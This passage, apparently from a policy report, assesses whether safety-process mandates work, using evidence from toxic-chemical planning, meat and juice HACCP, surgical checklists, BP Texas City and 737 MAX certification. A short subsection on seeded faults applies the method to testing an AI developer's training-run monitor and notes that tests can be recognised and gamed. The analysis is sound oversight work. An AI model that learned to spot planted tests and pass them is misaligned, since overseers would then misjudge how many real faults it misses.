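The researchers then ran six sample cases through eight of the questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The reports contained 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", and 168 of these gave no instruction that a user could carry out. Most of the 168 only stated a duty. For example, a developer might read that she must ensure human oversight but not how to do it.

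Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance" and advise companies to use the tools only for a first orientation. They did not track what users did next, so the harm is a reasonable fear but unproven. The tools might also have led some users to look at the Act who otherwise never would have.

### Why vague privacy law seemed to work in some places

Two well-known accounts of vague law in privacy research disagree, so it isn't clear that legislators should write precise rules, even if vagueness lets firms decide what a law means.

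Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that companies had turned their legal duties into policies, training sessions, impact assessments and paper trails, many of which only symbolized compliance. Vendors encouraged this by selling software that reduced the law to checklists. In earlier interviews, Waldman had found that engineers often understood privacy narrowly, for example as security or giving users notice, and that privacy had little influence on their product designs.

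Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which compares the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found the strongest corporate practices in the United States and Germany, where leading firms had senior privacy officers with a say in business decisions. Firms in France and Spain more often treated privacy as meeting formal requirements. American law was vague. The Federal Trade Commission could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and companies could not be sure what it would object to next, so some gave a senior person the job of anticipating its objections.

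National law can't explain the whole dispute, because both accounts include American companies. The accounts probably differ partly because the researchers talked to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan relied heavily on privacy officers at firms with a reputation for taking privacy seriously, while Waldman also talked to engineers. An officer can sincerely describe a programme that has never reached the people who write the code, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. Waldman also wrote later, after the market for compliance software had grown. Neither account measured whether users suffered fewer invasions of privacy, so neither can settle which practices were substantive by that standard.

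Bamberger and Mulligan's comparison between countries is still informative, because they interviewed similar people in each. They attribute the American and German results to a combination of broad legal duties, active regulators and privacy professionals with standing inside the firm. American companies also had to disclose many data breaches, so their managers worried about failing publicly. In Edelman's cases, by contrast, judges usually became involved only after employers had settled on a common practice. This suggests that a vague law works better when someone outside the firm keeps asking new questions, because the firm then can't rely on last year's form.

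### Can a ritual become a practice?

An empty process may also become substantive again. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) describes how this could happen through the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a reported result back to its source. People who repeatedly produce such records come to treat them as facts about the work, even if they began as sceptics. They then start keeping records that nobody has demanded. This helps explain how colonisation spreads, but Power argues that it can also strengthen a value that an organisation would otherwise neglect. For example, the cost of caring for a patient was only an idea of health economists until accounting made it something a hospital could act on.

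Power presents a theoretical model and does not count how often records strengthen a value rather than replace it. In the invented AI company, a reviewer who has signed the form every week for two years may have read more of the feedback than anyone else. She might be the first to notice that the raters like flattery, even though the form has no question about it. Her discovery will matter only if someone with authority over the training run is willing to act on it.

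## Have process mandates reduced harm where they were tried?

Some process mandates have probably reduced harm, usually modestly, while others have had no detectable effect. The best evidence concerns toxic chemicals and food, because researchers had measurements of the harm or of something close to it.

It is hard to estimate what would have happened without the mandate. If pollution is already falling, a study that only compares the years before and after a law will attribute the whole fall to the law. Stronger studies also follow firms that the law doesn't cover and subtract their change from that of the covered firms, a method called difference-in-differences.

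### Plans for using fewer toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring manufacturing plants to review their production and plan how to release fewer toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tracked just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws and found that releases fell further at plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that an earlier presentation of Bennear's research put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals compared with similar plants.

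This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but it has weaknesses. The figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database to which plants report their own releases. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount, so a plant that drops just below the threshold can seem to have stopped releasing the chemical. The totals are in pounds, so they count a mild chemical the same as a deadly one. States chose whether to pass these laws, so the 14 that did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution.

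Massachusetts shows why it matters to compare places with and without a mandate. It passed its planning law in 1989, after residents of Woburn blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia. Campaigners seemed likely to win bans on many chemicals, and industry negotiated the planning law to avoid them (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). The state later credited the law with at least part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87% fall in emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that emissions also fell faster than the national average in many New England states that had no comparable law.

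The Massachusetts survey has the same weakness. About 80% of facilities reported carrying out some of their projects, but nobody knows how many they would have carried out anyway. Firms that had just avoided a ban also had an unusually good reason to show that planning worked. Bennear's study is less open to the New England objection because it compares plants across many states, but it does not isolate the effect of the Massachusetts law.

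In a later study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) tracked 6,486 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that state pollution-prevention programmes cut a plant's yearly releases by 11 to 15%. The programmes they recorded offered technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, or imposed fees and penalties connected with reporting. None of these measures required plants to plan. By May 1991, 48 states had a pollution-prevention programme of some kind, so many of the plants in Bennear's comparison states were probably getting help too. Either the planning laws reduced releases beyond what that help achieved, or the states that required plans also gave more help.

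Bui and Kapon also found that a programme in one state reduced releases at plants in the same industry in other states, presumably because useful ideas spread. The effect seemed to fade slowly. These spillovers make a law look less effective than it is, because the plants used for comparison also improve.

Their own estimate is rather fragile, however. They found a direct effect only in states that had started a programme before 1990. Their data begin in 1988, so they cover at most one year before those programmes started. In the same states, average releases of chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act were 69% higher after adoption than before. The estimated reduction appears only after the statistical model adjusts for spillovers and for differences between plants, industries and years.

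The fees and penalties changed reported releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An earlier paper from the same research, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, warns that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that starts measuring honestly may report higher releases even if it pollutes no more than before.

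### Food safety plans

The measurements are more direct for meat and poultry. The USDA tested products for *Salmonella* before and after it introduced HACCP, and Coglianese and Lazer report that contamination fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. There was no comparison group, so these figures also include the effects of anything else that changed in the late 1990s.

They are also hard to reconcile with the condition of the plans. Most of the plants that the USDA examined closely had incomplete hazard analyses, and its inspectors were poorly equipped to judge a plan's design. If contamination fell anyway, either an incomplete plan can still do some good or something else caused the drop. The obvious candidate is the *Salmonella* standard that the USDA introduced alongside the plans, which gave plants a reason to reduce contamination regardless of the quality of their plans.

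The combined rate of infection with seven bacteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks also fell, by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Illness is closer to what the public cares about, but this drop is weaker evidence about HACCP, because people can catch these infections from many foods that the meat rule doesn't cover.

The HACCP rule that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued for fruit juice in 2001 provides a better test. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) applied difference-in-differences to records from 1998 to 2008. It estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its cost.

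One possible confounder is a separate rule requiring warning labels on untreated juice, which the FDA completed in July 1998 (*Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)*, 2001). That was near the start of Minor and Parrett's data, so the labels would explain a later fall only if they took years to work. The small number of outbreaks is a bigger worry. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* lists only 21, so one or two large ones could change the estimate considerably.

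The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* makes a different objection, that only apple and orange juice were causing problems and that the solution "was not HACCP, it was pasteurization". Its author had attended an FDA meeting about the rule and opposed the rule's breadth. But the mandate still worked if it led producers to analyse their hazards and decide to pasteurise. If nearly all of them needed the same remedy, though, the FDA could simply have required it and spared them the analysis. The FDA thought producers were less alike than that, noting that no two of them used the same ingredients, techniques and buildings.

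The FDA expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, or $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness that Minor and Parrett think it prevented. Whether that is a good price depends on how serious the illnesses were and how many others went unreported.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers the sharpest contrast between a promising trial and a disappointing mandate. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The checklist is a useful case because researchers have measured both how often hospitals report completing it and how many patients die. It is not a full process mandate, though, because it prescribes steps and doesn't require a hospital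 to analyse its own risks.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examines what happened when a whole province adopted checklists. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Of the 101 hospitals in the study, 37 had started using a checklist only that April.

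| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Size before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Evidence that staff followed the process | Patients receiving all six of the safety measures tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7% | Almost all large community hospitals later reported 99% or 100% compliance |

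Deaths fell substantially at the hospitals where measured adherence was imperfect, but at those that reported nearly perfect compliance, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range excludes a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half, but it includes smaller benefits that would still be worthwhile. If the small difference in Ontario was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

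The design of the earlier study may explain part of the gap. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so they could not separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes over the same months. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, which are the most like Ontario's, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be chance. Complications there fell significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

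The eight hospitals also received much more than a checklist. Each had a local leader for the project, the support of its management and a full-time data collector. Before introducing the checklist, the researchers told each local leader where the hospital was falling short. They then helped train the staff. Urbach and colleagues note that the only other studies to find effects of this size had included team training or a broader safety system with several checklists.

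That makes poor implementation a plausible explanation for Ontario's results. Hospitals there typically asked a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to decide whether a team had completed the checklist. The coordinator could truthfully record it as complete whether the surgeon had discussed the risks of the operation or just recited the list. Urbach and colleagues used administrative records and did not watch the teams, so they couldn't tell these cases apart. The compliance figures also date from 2013, well after the months in which they counted deaths.

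But some of their findings count against this explanation. All but four of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, which Urbach and colleagues assumed were more enthusiastic, did no better than late adopters.

Low-risk operations do not fully explain the result either. About 61% of Ontario's procedures were on patients who did not stay in hospital, and a fifth were on eyes, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But the fall in death rates was also not statistically significant among patients who stayed in hospital (1.71% to 1.58%) or emergency patients (4.51% to 4.12%).

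The follow-up was short. Urbach and colleagues compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted the checklist with a three-month period that began three months after adoption. Somewhat longer and shorter periods gave similar results, but a team may need years to change how its members talk to one another.

Evidence from Scotland provides some support for the idea that process mandates reduce harm. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes research by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) on hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. The surgical death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals introduced the checklist, 0.069 points a year while they were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. The overall relative reduction was 36.6%. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement,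 which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may have contributed to the reduction.

Other long studies are encouraging but uneven. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites a five-year Australian study in which deaths fell by 23.3%, and an Italian study in which deaths within 90 days fell by 27% but deaths within 30 days did not change.

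Training staff to use a checklist does not guarantee that it will reduce harm. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American checklist programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1.0% after it. Infections fell by about half after colorectal surgery but did not fall significantly after several other kinds of surgery. Because many outcomes were compared, the fall in colorectal infections may be due to chance.

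The checklist seems able to save lives when it changes how a team works, but the first study probably overstated the benefit a hospital should expect from adopting it. Ontario's results also show that a completion rate close to 100% can be nearly useless as a measure of success, because it cannot distinguish one hospital from another and may stay the same whether or not patients benefit.

### What separates the successes from the failures

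Results vary as much among private and voluntary programmes. Coglianese and Nash discuss a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities by Richard Andrews and his collaborators. Facilities that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than facilities with no such system, but no more on other measures. Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary programme for metal finishers and found that many of the improvements at participating firms had happened before the programme began.

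Planning seems to work best when firms discover remedies they can afford, and the Massachusetts law was based on the expectation that they would. Many of the researchers and officials at the conference Coglianese and Nash describe thought the largest environmental gains required heavy investment or a different business strategy. They doubted that requiring firms to manage well would bring about either by itself.

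The more successful programmes also tended to produce information about results. Manufacturers reported their releases to a public database, meat plants had their products tested, and the eight hospitals heard about their own shortcomings. Ontario's ministry, by contrast, published how often hospitals completed the checklist, which gave them a reason to complete it. In a British study that Coglianese and Nash cite, sites with environmental management systems kept better records and trained more workers than similar sites without them, but had just as many accidents. An inspector who checked only records and training would have rated those sites as safer.

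A third possibility is that process mandates work best when the regulator can evaluate a firm's plans, as Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020) conclude from earlier research in *Regulating Agencies*. That is plausible, but *Salmonella* declined in the meat plants even though inspectors could do little to evaluate the plants' plans. Testing the product may have made up for weak review of the plans, or better review might have reduced *Salmonella* further.

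The existing studies cannot settle such questions, because the programmes changed several things at once. Meat plants had to write plans, meet a contamination standard and undergo new tests, all starting at about the same time. The eight hospitals received training, feedback and attention from visiting researchers along with the checklist. To learn what testing adds, a government would have to require the same plans from two similar groups of plants and test the products of only one group. Randomised experiments are rare in this field, though one was done with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

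The evidence is thinnest for rare disasters. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, which Coglianese and Lazer mention as a hopeful sign for the federal rules that require chemical plants to plan against accidents. But the first of those rules dates from 1992 and the second from 1996, so neither existed for about the first half of that period. They also report general agreement that the rules improved safety practices, but the British sites had better practices too and did not have fewer accidents.

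## How can a process be tied to results when disasters are rare?

Governments mandate processes mostly where harm is hard to measure, so regulators who want to know whether a process works usually have to track something easier to observe that rises and falls with the harm. If they choose the wrong measure, it may improve while the danger grows.

### Testing the meat as well as the plan

US meat regulators had two such measures. Besides HACCP plans, the USDA's 1996 rule required slaughter plants to test for generic *E. coli*, bacteria common in animals' intestines. The USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) called these bacteria an excellent indicator of faecal contamination, the main way that dangerous bacteria get onto meat. Because generic *E. coli* are common, a plant can count them and notice that its controls are getting worse before anyone falls ill.

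FSIS also tested finished products for *Salmonella*. The final rule in the *Federal Register* (1996) applied the *Salmonella* standards to each plant from the date it had to have a HACCP plan. FSIS based the pass mark on how common *Salmonella* was nationally. For ground beef, the limit was 7.5% of samples testing positive. If a plant failed three series of tests in a row, the rule treated its plan as inadequate, however well written it was, and FSIS would suspend inspection. A plant cannot legally sell meat that has not passed inspection.

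These tests could not replace the plans. Coglianese and Lazer point out that inspectors can sample only a small share of the meat and that plants must sometimes ship it before the laboratory results arrive.

Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing its meat that November and found *Salmonella* in 47% of samples. A second round of tests in 1999 found it in 20.8%. When the company was about to fail for a third time, FSIS moved to suspend inspection, and the company sued.

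The company won its case, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. versus United States Department of Agriculture* (2001). Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote for a federal appeals court that the standard exceeded the USDA's powers. The law allowed the USDA to act when insanitary conditions in a plant might have made meat harmful. Supreme Beef argued that its *Salmonella* had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought, and the USDA did not dispute this. FSIS tested only the meat leaving the plant, so it could not tell whether the plant had caused the contamination. The USDA also conceded that *Salmonella* alone does not make raw meat harmful in the legal sense, since normal cooking kills it. The ruling left the USDA without authority to shut down plants for exceeding the standard, as CIDRAP News reported in *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001).

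The decision was fairly narrow, since Higginbotham did not accept the company's broader claim that the USDA could never use such tests as evidence about conditions inside a plant. His objection also makes sense as a point about measurement, because FSIS would have learned more about how well the plant was working by testing the meat both when it arrived and when it left.

But *Salmonella* from a supplier is just as dangerous to customers as *Salmonella* from the plant. FSIS argued that a plant must match its controls to the meat it buys, and a plant that can fail because of bad trimmings has a reason to buy better ones. So the best measure for judging the plant was not the best one for protecting the people who ate the meat. Legislators who want to tie a process to results need to decide which of these purposes the measure should serve, and give the regulator the power to enforce it.

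### How safe is a plant with a clean record?

FSIS could find *Salmonella* in a sizable share of samples, but a refinery may run for decades without a major explosion. Its managers may reasonably want to know how much that record proves about its safety.

Suppose that a system faces a series of independent trials and has the same chance *p* of failing each one. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became a 5% fluke:

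(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When the failure rate *p* is small, its 95% upper bound after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the system might still fail as often as once in 100. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

Each year that a refinery operates might count as one trial. Twenty years without a major explosion are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 14%. Showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 years without one. A regulator could instead observe 300 refineries for one year, but the result would describe the average refinery, not any particular one.

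Tests are also seldom independent. Thirty thousand tests under nearly identical conditions may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred varied ones, because a system that passes the first will probably pass the rest. And the bound does not apply to conditions that the tests left out.

### The wrong measure at Texas City

Managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, used a measure that seemed to avoid this problem. They tracked injuries per 100 full-time workers each year, since minor injuries are much more common than explosions. In July 2004 they told a visiting BP executive that the rate was their best ever.

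On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, and the liquid escaped through a stack and formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire and exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

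The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the refinery's low injury rate was a "misleading indicator" of the risk of a major accident. Most injuries at work come from events such as falls and vehicle accidents, whereas explosions come from corroded pipes, broken alarms and overfilled vessels. A refinery can become better at preventing falls while its pipes wear out. In 2004 the refinery's staff recorded 48,000 observations under a programme to make workers behave more safely, but the programme did not usually examine equipment or management.

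The injury rate was a poor measure even of deaths. Three accidents killed three workers at the refinery in 2004, but the official formula for the rate excludes deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as an injury.

Better evidence was available. The number of leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If leaks happened independently and at a steady rate, chance would rarely change the yearly count by more than about 60. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's senior executives had considered intervening but did not because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates.

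On the CSB's recommendation, BP appointed an outside panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. It added that other companies had made the same mistake.

Investigators who know that a plant exploded will nearly always find warnings, so they can easily overestimate how clear those warnings were beforehand. The Baker panel partly avoided this problem by examining all five of BP's US refineries. It found serious weaknesses at Texas City, where the disaster had happened, and at the other four. Those four may have been lucky, but the finding also means that nobody could have predicted from the weaknesses alone which refinery would explode, or when.

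### Near misses and early warnings

An alternative to measuring injury rates is to count near misses, events that could have caused a disaster but did not. They are more common than disasters but, unlike most falls, have similar causes. For example, in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of its gauge.

A near miss is useful only if somebody records it and somebody else looks at the record. The operators did not report the high levels, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed them. The stack had released flammable material eight times before the disaster. BP never entered three of these incidents in any database and investigated only two as safety incidents. In its plan for 2005, the refinery admitted that staff were not reporting everything "in fear of consequences".

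Counts of near misses are hard to interpret because a rise may mean either that a plant has become more dangerous or that its workers have become more willing to report. Calls to a whistleblowing hotline have the same problem. Automatic instrument readings are less ambiguous because nobody has to volunteer them.

Another option is to use leading indicators, which track whether safeguards are in good order before anything goes wrong. Examples are the share of equipment inspections done on time and the share of safety recommendations carried out. Lagging indicators, such as leaks and near misses, count failures that have already happened. The Baker panel recommended that BP use both.

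Many leading indicators are weak because they measure the process again instead of its results. At Texas City, staff ticked off steps in the startup procedure that they had not completed, and marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. A manager who tracked the percentage of completed checklists would have seen a good score and missed both problems.

An indicator deserves more trust if someone has shown that it correlates with the harm. This is difficult to show for rare disasters because there are so few cases, which is also why a clean record proves little. A regulator can still check part of the connection, for instance by testing whether plants that inspect their pipes on time have fewer leaks.

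### Planting faults on purpose

In a seeded-fault test, the tester plants known faults and counts how many the safety process catches. She does not have to wait for something to go wrong, and she knows in advance which faults the process should catch.

Such a test might have helped at Texas City. The tower's separate alarm for high levels failed to sound, and staff had not completed the instrument checks before the startup. A technician could have tested the alarm by sending it a false signal of a high level.

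The same method can test people or software. Suppose an AI developer uses a monitoring program to look for faults in its training runs. A tester plants 50 faults, and the monitor catches 45. The detection rate is 90%, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval (by the Wilson method) is wide, at roughly 79 to 96%. The monitor might therefore miss anywhere from 4% to 21% of such faults. If the tester planted 500 faults and the monitor caught 450, the interval would narrow to about 87 to 92%.

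The tester should also run the monitor on material without faults. A monitor that always raised the alarm would catch all 50 faults but be useless, because the staff would soon stop responding.

A detection rate can help estimate a risk that is too small to observe directly. Suppose careful audits of a sample show that 1 training run in 1,000 contains a serious fault. If the monitor misses 10% of these faults, one will get through in about 1 run in 10,000. Showing a rate that low by counting failures alone would take about 30,000 runs with no missed faults. The estimate is rough. If the monitor actually misses 21% of faults, one will get through in about 1 run in 5,000.

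The tester can also estimate how many faults remain. If the monitor found 18 real faults during the same test, a detection rate of 90% would suggest that there were about 20 in all and that it missed about two.

All these calculations assume that real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones. They may well be harder, because a tester can plant only the faults she has thought of. Hazard reviewers at Texas City had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible, so a tester who relied on their review would have left out the fault that led to the explosion. Planted faults also have to be harmless and easy to remove, which rules out some of the most realistic ones. It helps to copy faults from past accidents and near misses, and to ask people from outside the firm to invent new ones.

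Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. If planted faults always arrive on the first Monday of the month, or all come from the same template, the detection rate can rise to 100% without anyone getting better at finding real faults. Software can have the same problem if its developers tune it on old test cases. The tester can reduce this by varying the faults and their timing, and keeping some faults secret until the day of the test.

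### Why rewards can spoil a measure

A good measure of safety can become unreliable once someone's pay depends on it. Suppose a manager will earn a bonus if reported near misses fall. She can repair the pumps that cause them, or she can make the reporting form longer so that workers report fewer of them. Both would earn her the bonus, but changing the form costs less. Once enough managers do this, a low number of reported near misses is only weak evidence of safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law.

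At Texas City, safety accounted for 10% of the staff bonus and cutting costs for 50%. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the scheme was the injury rate. After a fire in 2004, BP's investigators wrote that the incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". The reported injury rate may still have been fairly accurate, since the Baker panel thought BP had greatly improved the everyday safety of its workers. If so, the main problem with the bonus was that it directed attention to everyday injuries rather than disasters.

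If the reward is removed, people may neglect the work. In 2002 the refinery completed 95% of the actions that its process safety reviews called for. By 2004 the figure had dropped to 79%, and the process safety manager said that it had fallen since 2003, when the measure stopped counting towards bonuses. Given how staff treated their checklists, they may have completed some of the earlier actions only on paper, but the bonus seems to have had some effect.

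Using several measures makes gaming harder, especially if a trick that improves one makes another look worse. For example, a plant that stops reporting small leaks may still have to explain why it is losing more chemicals than before. Changing the tests also helps, because staff cannot prepare for a fault they have never seen. But it makes results from different years harder to compare, so a tester might keep a few secret faults the same and replace the others.

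The safest approach includes at least one measure that the firm does not control. During the second series of tests at Supreme Beef, the company tested companion samples itself. Higginbotham records that the company found *Salmonella* in 7.5% of them, exactly the pass mark, while FSIS found it in 20.8% of the samples it tested. The difference may be innocent, since bacteria can be spread unevenly even within one batch of meat. But if FSIS had relied on the company's figures, the plant would have passed.

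## What must a regulator know to judge a safety process?

A regulator can learn from tests that a safety plan isn't working, but she has to understand the plan to find out why. Where disasters are rare and no good test exists, she may have to rely almost entirely on her own judgement of the plan.

A regulator has three tasks, each harder than the last. Suppose a sausage maker's plan sets a cooking temperature and requires workers to record it every hour. To check that the plan exists, the regulator needs only a list of what it must contain. To check that the plant follows it, she has to visit, read the log and perhaps put her own thermometer in the cooker. To judge whether the plan is good, she has to know whether that temperature kills the bacteria in that sausage and whether new bacteria could get in later, for instance from the slicing machine.

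Coglianese and Lazer note that how often an inspector should visit depends on what she needs to see. An occasional visit is enough to check whether a plant has bought a refrigerator. Checking that workers keep surfaces clean may require her to be there almost continuously, because they might clean only while she is watching. However often she visits, she also needs to understand the plant's plan to judge it.

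### Meat inspectors who were always there

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the work of meat and poultry inspectors in *Meat and Poultry* (2002). FSIS, the USDA's inspection service, had about 7,500 inspectors for about 5,000 plants that year. About 3,400 of them checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell, and the other 4,100 oversaw the plants' HACCP plans. FSIS did not expect the second group to decide whether a plan was scientifically sound, because it knew they lacked the expertise.

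Inspectors also struggled with the easier tasks. When FSIS sent reviewers to random samples of plants in three districts, they found that inspectors at about 91% of the plants had failed to record basic defects, such as a hazard analysis without documents to support it. In the 2001 fiscal year, inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55% of plants nationwide, which surprised FSIS officials when GAO showed them the figure. A blank record did not always mean that a plant was well run. Specialist reviewers found serious failures to carry out the plan at 43 plants, and at 10 of these the inspectors had recorded nothing in the previous 12 months.

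An inspector who can't judge a plan directly can still learn from repeated failures. Under the HACCP rules, a violation that recurs suggests the plant's system is inadequate. But FSIS had not defined what counted as a repeat. GAO's figures show 113 repeats among 167 violation records at one large plant and 19 among 173 at another. Without common criteria, it is hard to tell how much of that difference arose because inspectors classified repeats differently.

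These specialists carried out the in-depth reviews that found significant violations at nearly all of 47 plants. FSIS had picked the plants because it suspected serious problems, so the results probably overstate how bad ordinary plants were. Still, 15 of the 47 plants had not listed the pathogen that prompted the review as a likely hazard. Another plant had identified a biological hazard in arriving animals but named the USDA's own inspections as the control.

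FSIS chose 31 of the 47 plants because they had failed two rounds of *Salmonella* tests. Using an outcome measure to decide where to send experts is sensible when they are scarce.

FSIS had very few experts. In October 2001, it introduced "consumer safety officers" with training in microbiology, statistics and the design of HACCP plans. By May 2002 it had 32 of them, and one official thought it might need 500. The office in Alameda, California, had two officers for more than 500 plants and expected reviewing every plan to take at least four years. At that pace, each officer would review a plant about every four working days, and the first reviews would be four years old by the time the officers reached the last plant. The office in Albany, New York, had five officers for more than 800 plants and expected to need another two to five years.

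The officers' reviews of 59 plants in one district led FSIS to suspend three, threaten 17 with enforcement and advise 24 to reassess their plans within 30 days.

Even a professional auditor can accept a review programme in place of the reviews themselves. In 1999, GAO recommended that FSIS review every plant's plan. GAO now lists that recommendation as implemented, citing conferences for supervisors, checks in each district and a programme of in-depth reviews. But by mid-2002, the in-depth reviews had covered only about 1% of plants.

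### Seafood inspectors who came once a year

Under HACCP, the FDA inspected seafood firms yearly, up from about once every four years. But according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2001), about half of the visits in three large districts were only paperwork reviews because the chosen product was not in production. The FDA's manual recommended a return visit, but inspectors generally lacked the time and staff to make one. The visits were unannounced, which makes it harder for a firm to put on a show for the inspector but also makes it more likely that the line will be idle.

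In 1999, inspectors found that 22% of the products that needed a plan had none, and that more than half of the existing plans had serious deficiencies. The share of firms whose plans had all the required parts rose from 31% in 1998 to 44% in 1999, so the inspections may have helped. But the FDA, unlike the meat regulators, had no measurements of contamination from before HACCP, so it couldn't tell whether better plans had made the fish safer.

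The FDA also published a guide to seafood hazards, which its inspectors used when deciding whether a product needed a plan. The guide did not list methylmercury, which can damage the nervous system, as a likely hazard, and the FDA advised firms and inspectors not to treat it as one. At the same time, the FDA was telling pregnant women to avoid four kinds of fish because of methylmercury. It reasoned that most commercial fish contain very little, and that people seldom eat shark and swordfish, which contain a lot. That may have been reasonable, but if a regulator's central guide is wrong, inspectors who rely on it will all approve plans with the same gap, because they are again checking plans against a list even though they seem to be judging quality.

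Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance. Advance approval lets a regulator object before a firm has built its operation around a bad plan, but it takes staff, and the regulator still has to inspect the plant later. Coglianese and Lazer think the FDA reviewed plans only afterwards because it had less money.

### How aviation regulators lost track of a design change

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down and the pilots could not regain control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design as safe in 2017.

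US law allows the FAA to delegate parts of certification to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new to the work.

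Boeing told the FAA early on that the 737 Max's MCAS software would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail. In 2016, during test flights, Boeing gave the software more power to push the nose down in some conditions, but did not send the FAA documents describing the change. FAA staff involved in the test flights knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) gives this account, based on an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

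Some people in the FAA therefore knew about the change, but the certification engineers who had to judge it did not. The documents would not have helped them much, because Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for an older model. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, and too late to influence the design. It had at first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but later delegated that review to Boeing too.

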